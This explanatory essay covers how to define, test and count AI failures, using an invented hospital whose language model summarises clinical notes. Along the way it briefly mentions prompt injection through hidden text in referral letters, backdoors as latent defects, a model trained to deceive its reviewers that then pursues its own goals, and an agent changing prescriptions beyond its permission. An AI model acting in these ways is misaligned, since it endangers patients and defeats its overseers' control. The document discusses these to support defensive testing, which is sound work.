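*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that we should judge all efforts to reduce harm from AI on their merits, rather than drawing arbitrary distinctions between them. This is a good principle for dividing a research budget, but it does not rule out a narrow register. The hospital has a reason for its register's boundary, because its pharmacists can prevent medication errors.

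Problems arise when people use the register for another purpose. If a company announced that its products had caused no AI failures this year, many readers would think the products had caused no harm. But the announcement could be true even if the company's scheduling software was injuring warehouse workers. Grouping "indirect" harms with "speculative" ones makes this mistake easier, because it makes back injuries and carbon emissions sound as doubtful as an AI takeover.

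### Which exclusions are justified?

Gao and colleagues want to help downstream developers prevent direct harm from the AI in their software. Some of the exclusions serve this purpose, but others result only from the definition's wording.

| Harm | What keeps it out | Does the exclusion serve the purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural harm | No component has to misbehave | Yes |
| Carbon emissions | They don't depend on whether the output is right | Yes |
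| Systems that work as intended | The behaviour is intended and correct | Only if "unsafe" covers dangers the developer should have foreseen |
| Latent defects | Nobody has been hurt yet | No |
| Small harms to many users | Each one seems too minor to record | No |
| Sudden catastrophe | The word "speculative" | No |
| Gradual catastrophe | The harm is indirect | Yes, but not for its smaller causes |

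The exclusion of latent defects is the hardest to defend, because prevention consists largely of finding defects before they hurt anyone. A developer who discovers a backdoor has found what Gao and colleagues want developers to look for. Engineers already call such a defect a "fault", so it makes sense not to call it a failure, but a team that records only failures will not record it.

The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so whether a thousand misheard words are a thousand small AI failures or one large one depends on how people count. A developer can measure the difference in errors between rural and city children and reduce it with better data, so the definition's purpose doesn't justify ignoring it.

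Whether the definition covers harm from the drug pump depends on what "immediate" means. If it means "soon", the definition excludes a patient whose kidneys fail after two years, even though a faulty component caused the damage and a developer could have prevented it. If it means "direct", the definition includes that patient. The second meaning is more useful to developers, and Gao and colleagues could have made it clear by writing "direct" throughout.

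## How can a team test for and count AI failures?

Before a team can count AI failures, it has to settle the questions that Gao and colleagues leave open, such as where the AI component ends and how serious a harm must be to qualify. It should settle them before looking at any results, while nobody knows which answers would lower the count.

In this invented example, a hospital uses a language model to summarise clinical notes, the records that doctors and nurses write about a patient. The tool produces 20,000 summaries a month, and staff read them when they take over a patient's care. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor who relies on it may prescribe penicillin.

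### Seven decisions before the first count

The hospital's rules might look like this:

1. Draw the component's boundary. The component is the language model and its prompt. The program that fetches the notes is outside it, so if that program fetches the wrong patient's notes and the model summarises them accurately, the hospital has a serious problem but not an AI failure.
2. State the standard of correct behaviour. Everything in a summary must have support in the notes, and the summary must include every allergy and current medicine. It must also not suggest a treatment, which would be unsafe even if the suggestion happened to be right.
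3. List the harms and set a threshold. The harms are a wrong or missing treatment, a delay in treatment and a leak of private information. The first two count if the patient needs extra care as a result, and a leak counts if anyone outside the care team sees the information. Ten wasted minutes do not count.
4. Set a time window. Harm counts if it appears within 30 days of somebody first reading the summary. It still counts if a doctor acted on the summary, unless the doctor had a realistic chance to notice the mistake.
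5. Say how to count attacks. If somebody hides instructions in a referral letter and the model obeys them, the result is an AI failure with "attack" as its cause. If somebody steals an accurate summary, it is not.
6. Choose who judges. Two clinicians who did not build the tool compare each summary with the notes, without seeing each other's answers. A third settles disagreements.
7. Log near misses separately. A wrong summary that has harmed nobody goes into its own log, with a note of who or what prevented the harm.

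The boundary also has to cover where and how people use the tool. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should behave properly. She argues that without one, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. The hospital's tool might be meant for typed notes about adult patients. If a doctor uses it on a child's notes, the hospital should record any mistake but keep it out of the failure rate for adults.

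A standard of correctness should allow the tool to report uncertainty. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat a system's behaviour as reliable when it finds that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. By this rule, a summary that flags two conflicting doses for the doctor to check is correct. The hospital should also record how often the tool refers cases, since a tool that referred every case would never fail under this standard but would be useless.

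Sidhu and colleagues list an open problem: whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. The hospital can settle this for its own purposes by counting summaries. A summary with three mistakes then counts as one failure, and the same mistake in 40 summaries counts as 40 if each leads to harm.

The hospital can't rely on software alone to find failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Staff need an easy way to report a bad summary. The tool should also keep the model's original text, because a corrected version in the patient's record would hide the mistake. Legal duties to report serious incidents have their own thresholds, which the hospital has to check separately.

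### Which failures should the team look for?

Engineers use an established method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list what might go wrong with a component. A failure mode is a particular way of failing, such as omitting an allergy. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), analysts work forward from each failure mode, identify its causes and effects, and choose measures to prevent it or limit the damage.

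To decide what to fix first, many teams calculate a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

*Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* describes a version in which a team discusses each failure mode and scores it from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Higher scores are worse. This is easy to get wrong for detection, where 1 means somebody will almost certainly notice the failure in time and 10 means noticing it is almost impossible. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* applies the method to cheating and other exam problems, using verbal scales that run from "no" to "hazardous" for severity and from "almost never" to "almost certain" for occurrence.

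The hospital's team might produce these scores:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a doctor's job title wrongly | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |
| Lists a medicine the patient no longer takes | 7 | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| Omits a drug allergy | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

The wrong job title comes first and the missing allergy last, which is absurd. This happens because the scores are ordinal, meaning they show only which of two things is worse. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. If the team replaced the 10 at the top of the severity scale with 20, the order of severity would stay the same, but the missing allergy would score 200 and move to first place.

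*Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance*, which uses FMEA to study working practices on farms, explains the objection in similar terms. Multiplying the scores treats ranks as quantities and assumes that the three scales have the same metric. The results range from 1 to 1,000, which suggests far more precision than the original scores contain. Three whole numbers from 1 to 10 can give only 120 different products.

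The team can avoid the problem by sorting failure modes by severity first, and using the other two scores only to order those of equal severity. This would put the missing allergy at the top without any arithmetic. The team can also check the list against experience. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams' analyses of how staff use two antibiotics with the hospital's incident reports. A software team could check its analysis against its near-miss log and add any failure mode found only in the log.

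The method has other limits when the component is a language model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that classical risk assessment assumes people can broadly identify failure modes in advance, whereas language models can fail in ways that hide the error. For example, an invented blood test result looks like a real one. The occurrence score may also be little more than a guess. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions in pursuit of its own goals. The severity is rated "catastrophic" and the occurrence is rated "low but non-zero", a rating that could mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion.

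Khlaaf includes FMEA among the hardware methods she considers unsuitable for AI-based systems. She points out that it belongs inside an analysis of the whole system, which the hospital could do with STPA. This is a good argument against treating FMEA as proof that the tool is safe, but the hospital can still use FMEA to tell reviewers what to look for.

### The 2026 version for AI

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by listing 12 failure modes with their typical causes, the signals that might reveal them and the controls that might prevent them. Their summary table has no risk priority number. Instead, they place each failure mode at one or more of four levels:

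| Level | What goes wrong | Example for the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical component | The model, its data or the software that serves it | The model invents a diagnosis |
| Operational loop | The way an agent chooses steps, checks them and stops | An agent skips the step that compares its summary with the notes |
| Agentic conduct | The agent acts outside its permission | An agent changes a prescription when it may only write summaries |
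| Network and governance | Several agents, or the organisation's oversight of them | One agent shortens another's summary and drops the allergy |

The hospital's current tool only writes summaries, so most of its failures would be at the component level. Pan and colleagues list missing citations and contradictions with the source as signals of unsupported statements, and checks on where information came from as a control. The hospital could make the tool link each statement to a line in the notes, which would also speed up the reviewers' work. A growing number of errors on a fixed set of test cases is one signal of changes in the data. The hospital could keep 50 old notes with agreed summaries and rerun the tool on them every week.

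The four levels cover more than AI failures as Gao and colleagues define them. If two agents each do their own job properly but information about the allergy is lost between them, it may be impossible to say which one misbehaved. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. If such an answer causes no harm, it can't be an AI failure under Gao and colleagues' definition, but it belongs in the near-miss log because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time.

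They do suggest calculating risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, which avoids the flaw in the risk priority number. This works if severity is a real quantity, such as extra days in hospital. If 1.5% of summaries were faulty and each faulty summary added an average of half a day, the 20,000 monthly summaries would add about 150 days. The average can still mislead because most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, as Pan and colleagues note of agents.

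### Two reviewers and 600 summaries

At the end of a month, the invented hospital draws 600 of its 20,000 summaries at random. Its two reviewers judge each one against the standard of correct behaviour, without considering harm yet.

| | Reviewer B flags it | Reviewer B passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A flags it | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Reviewer A passes it | 6 | 579 | 585 |
| Total | 15 | 585 | 600 |

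The reviewers agree on 9 + 579 = 588 summaries, or 98%. Most of that agreement comes from each reviewer flagging only 15 summaries, or 2.5%. If each had chosen 15 at random without reading any, they would both flag a given summary 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06% of the time and both pass it 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of the time. They would agree on about 95.1% of summaries.

Cohen's kappa, which Gao and colleagues' annotators also used, corrects for this:

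kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.98 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) ≈ 0.59

The reviewers achieved about 59% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Both flagged only nine of the 21 summaries that at least one of them flagged. The hospital should find out why before it blames either reviewer. Perhaps only one of them flags a summary for omitting a medicine that the patient stopped last week. If so, the rule about current medicines needs a sentence about recently stopped medicines.

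If the hospital counts only the nine agreed cases, the rate of faulty summaries is 9/600 = 1.5%. Another random 600 would give a slightly different number, so the hospital needs a range as well. The Wilson interval is a good choice when failures are rare, because it never goes below zero. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of summaries, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

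With p = 0.015 and n = 600, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.8%. For the whole month, the best estimate is 300 faulty summaries, with a plausible range of about 160 to 570.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If the third clinician decided that all 12 disputed summaries were also faulty, the rate would be 21/600 = 3.5%, outside the interval. Checking more summaries would narrow the interval but would not settle what counts as a mistake. The interval is also valid only if the sample is random. If the reviewers took all 600 summaries from one quiet ward, they would learn little about the emergency department.

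### The same model with fewer failures

The nine agreed cases are not yet AI failures, because the definition also requires harm. If staff corrected seven of them before anyone was harmed, and the other two led to harm above the hospital's threshold, the team counts two AI failures.

| What the hospital counts | Cases in 600 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Estimate for the month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
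| Summaries that either reviewer flagged | 21 | 3.5% | 2.3% to 5.3% | 700 |
| Summaries that both flagged | 9 | 1.5% | 0.8% to 2.8% | 300 |
| Summaries that both flagged and that led to harm | 2 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1.2% | 67 |

The model produced the same 600 summaries in every row, so the fall from nine to two measures how well the staff check its work. The number could rise again in a winter when they have less time to read. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* cites a real example of such checking, a 2026 analysis of 200 draft notes from AI tools that listen to consultations, in which clinicians frequently corrected factual details.

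The timing of the review also affects the count. If reviewers read summaries on the day the model wrote them, they would have to correct any dangerous mistakes they found, which would prevent some of the harm they were supposed to count. A review at the end of the month avoids this but leaves mistakes uncorrected for longer. The hospital could do both, as long as it logs the early corrections as near misses.

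Comparing hospitals by AI failures alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a second invented hospital uses a worse model but has more careful staff:

| In a sample of 600 | First hospital | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty summaries | 9 | 18 |
| Faulty summaries that staff corrected in time | 7 | 17 |
| AI failures | 2 | 1 |

The second hospital has half as many AI failures, although its model is wrong twice as often. A buyer who chose that model for its lower failure count and gave it to busier staff might regret the choice. Each hospital should therefore publish both the rate of faulty summaries and the number that led to harm. But samples of 600 are barely large enough to distinguish 9 faulty summaries from 18, and far too small to distinguish 2 failures from 1.

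Teams also have to count the same thing if they want to compare failure rates. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on AI tools that write clinical notes, says that even studies with low hallucination rates report about 1–3%, and that rates vary a lot with the method. Some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. The hospital counts omissions, so its 1.5% is not comparable with a hallucination rate of 1.5% elsewhere.

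The unit of counting matters just as much. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management. The 1.47% is not directly comparable to the hospital's 1.5%, which counts whole summaries. If each note had 20 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently, about 26% of notes would contain at least one.

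A count with no denominator is even harder to interpret. Two AI failures a month would be worrying in a clinic that produced 100 summaries, but much less so in a hospital that produced 20,000. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 occasions when four companies' self-driving test cars left autonomous mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They could study each company's rate only because the records also gave the miles driven. For software, they suggest counting hours of work or calls to tools instead.

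### What can zero failures show?

If both reviewers passed all 600 summaries, the true failure rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent cases, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

The rule follows from asking how high the true rate p could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. The chance that all n summaries are good is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this equal to 5% gives

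(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 600 clean summaries, the limit is 0.5%, which allows up to 100 faulty summaries a month. To support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, the hospital would need to review 30,000 summaries and find no faults, and the tool produces fewer than that in a month. A supplier that advertises no failures in 50 trials has shown only that the rate is probably below 6%.

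The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. In the example with 15 flags each, each reviewer caught only nine of the 15 that the other flagged, or 60%. If a single reviewer who catches 60% of faulty summaries passes all 600, the limit rises from 0.5% to 0.5%/0.6, or about 0.8%.

A language model may give a different answer each time it does the same task, and a single clean run of a test set can miss this kind of unreliability. Pan and colleagues recommend repeating each task and reporting how often all the attempts succeed. If a model had a 98.5% chance of summarising a note correctly on each independent attempt, it would have only about a 93% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

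### Attacks need a separate test

The hospital measured its failure rate on ordinary notes, so even a very low rate is little evidence that the model would withstand a determined attacker. A certain sentence in tiny white type might make the model omit allergies. If nobody has yet sent a letter containing that sentence, checking all 20,000 summaries would not reveal the weakness.

Random tests may rarely include the conditions that carry most of the risk, so Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on those conditions. They call this accelerated testing, a term from reliability engineering. Testers might corrupt an AI agent's memory, plant instructions in documents it reads or make one of its tools fail.

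The hospital could ask testers to hide instructions in 200 invented referral letters. If none of the instructions worked, the hospital could not use the rule of three to put the success rate below 1.5%, because the 200 letters are not a random sample of the letters a future attacker might write. A more skilled tester might succeed at the first attempt. The hospital should report what the testers tried, how long they had and what they knew about the tool, and should report the result separately from the 1.5% for ordinary use.

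A test attack that succeeds harms no patient, so it belongs in the near-miss log, but the hospital should still repair the weakness.

### What UL 3115 asks for

A team may also want somebody outside to check its work. Gao and colleagues point to UL 3115, a safety framework for AI products, as one attempt to turn general principles into something engineers can apply. The testing and certification company UL Solutions published it on 31 October 2025 as an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria for new technologies that have no established UL standard (UL Solutions, 2025).

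UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* describes a framework that applies to anything from a chatbot to a circuit breaker, alongside the existing standards for each kind of product. Evaluators look at three areas:

- technical matters, such as reliability, risk management and quality management
- ethical matters, such as fairness and the protection of private data
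- governance, such as documentation and how the company manages the product over its life

They first agree on the intended use, the AI functions and the boundaries of the evaluation, much as the hospital did. They then review the user interface, including any way for people to override the AI, followed by the company's risk management and the evidence from its design and testing. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* contrasts UL 3115, which applies to a particular product, with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

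UL Solutions' public descriptions give no maximum failure rate and no rule for counting failures. In the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, says the evaluation currently works "entirely through document review", with no physical testing, so it depends heavily on what the customer provides. He also says "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which presumably means evaluators read the customer's test results. If the hospital's supplier had tested its model only on tidy notes, the review would catch this only if the documents described the notes and the evaluator thought to ask about untidy ones.

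According to Slone, a certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), the certificate is valid for three years, with a yearly check, and customers must report every change to the product. UL Solutions then decides whether to assess the product again. If a customer fails to report a change, the certificate becomes invalid. A developer who builds on another company's model could have trouble complying if that company updated the model without notice.

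The terms also require customers to record every complaint they learn about and to tell UL Solutions promptly if they discover that a product could create a substantial hazard. Both duties apply even if nobody has been harmed, so they can cover events that a count of AI failures would miss. But a complaints record includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how many times the product was used. The terms leave customers responsible for testing their own products, so the supplier of the hospital's tool would still need independent reviewers to check random samples of its summaries to know how often they were wrong.
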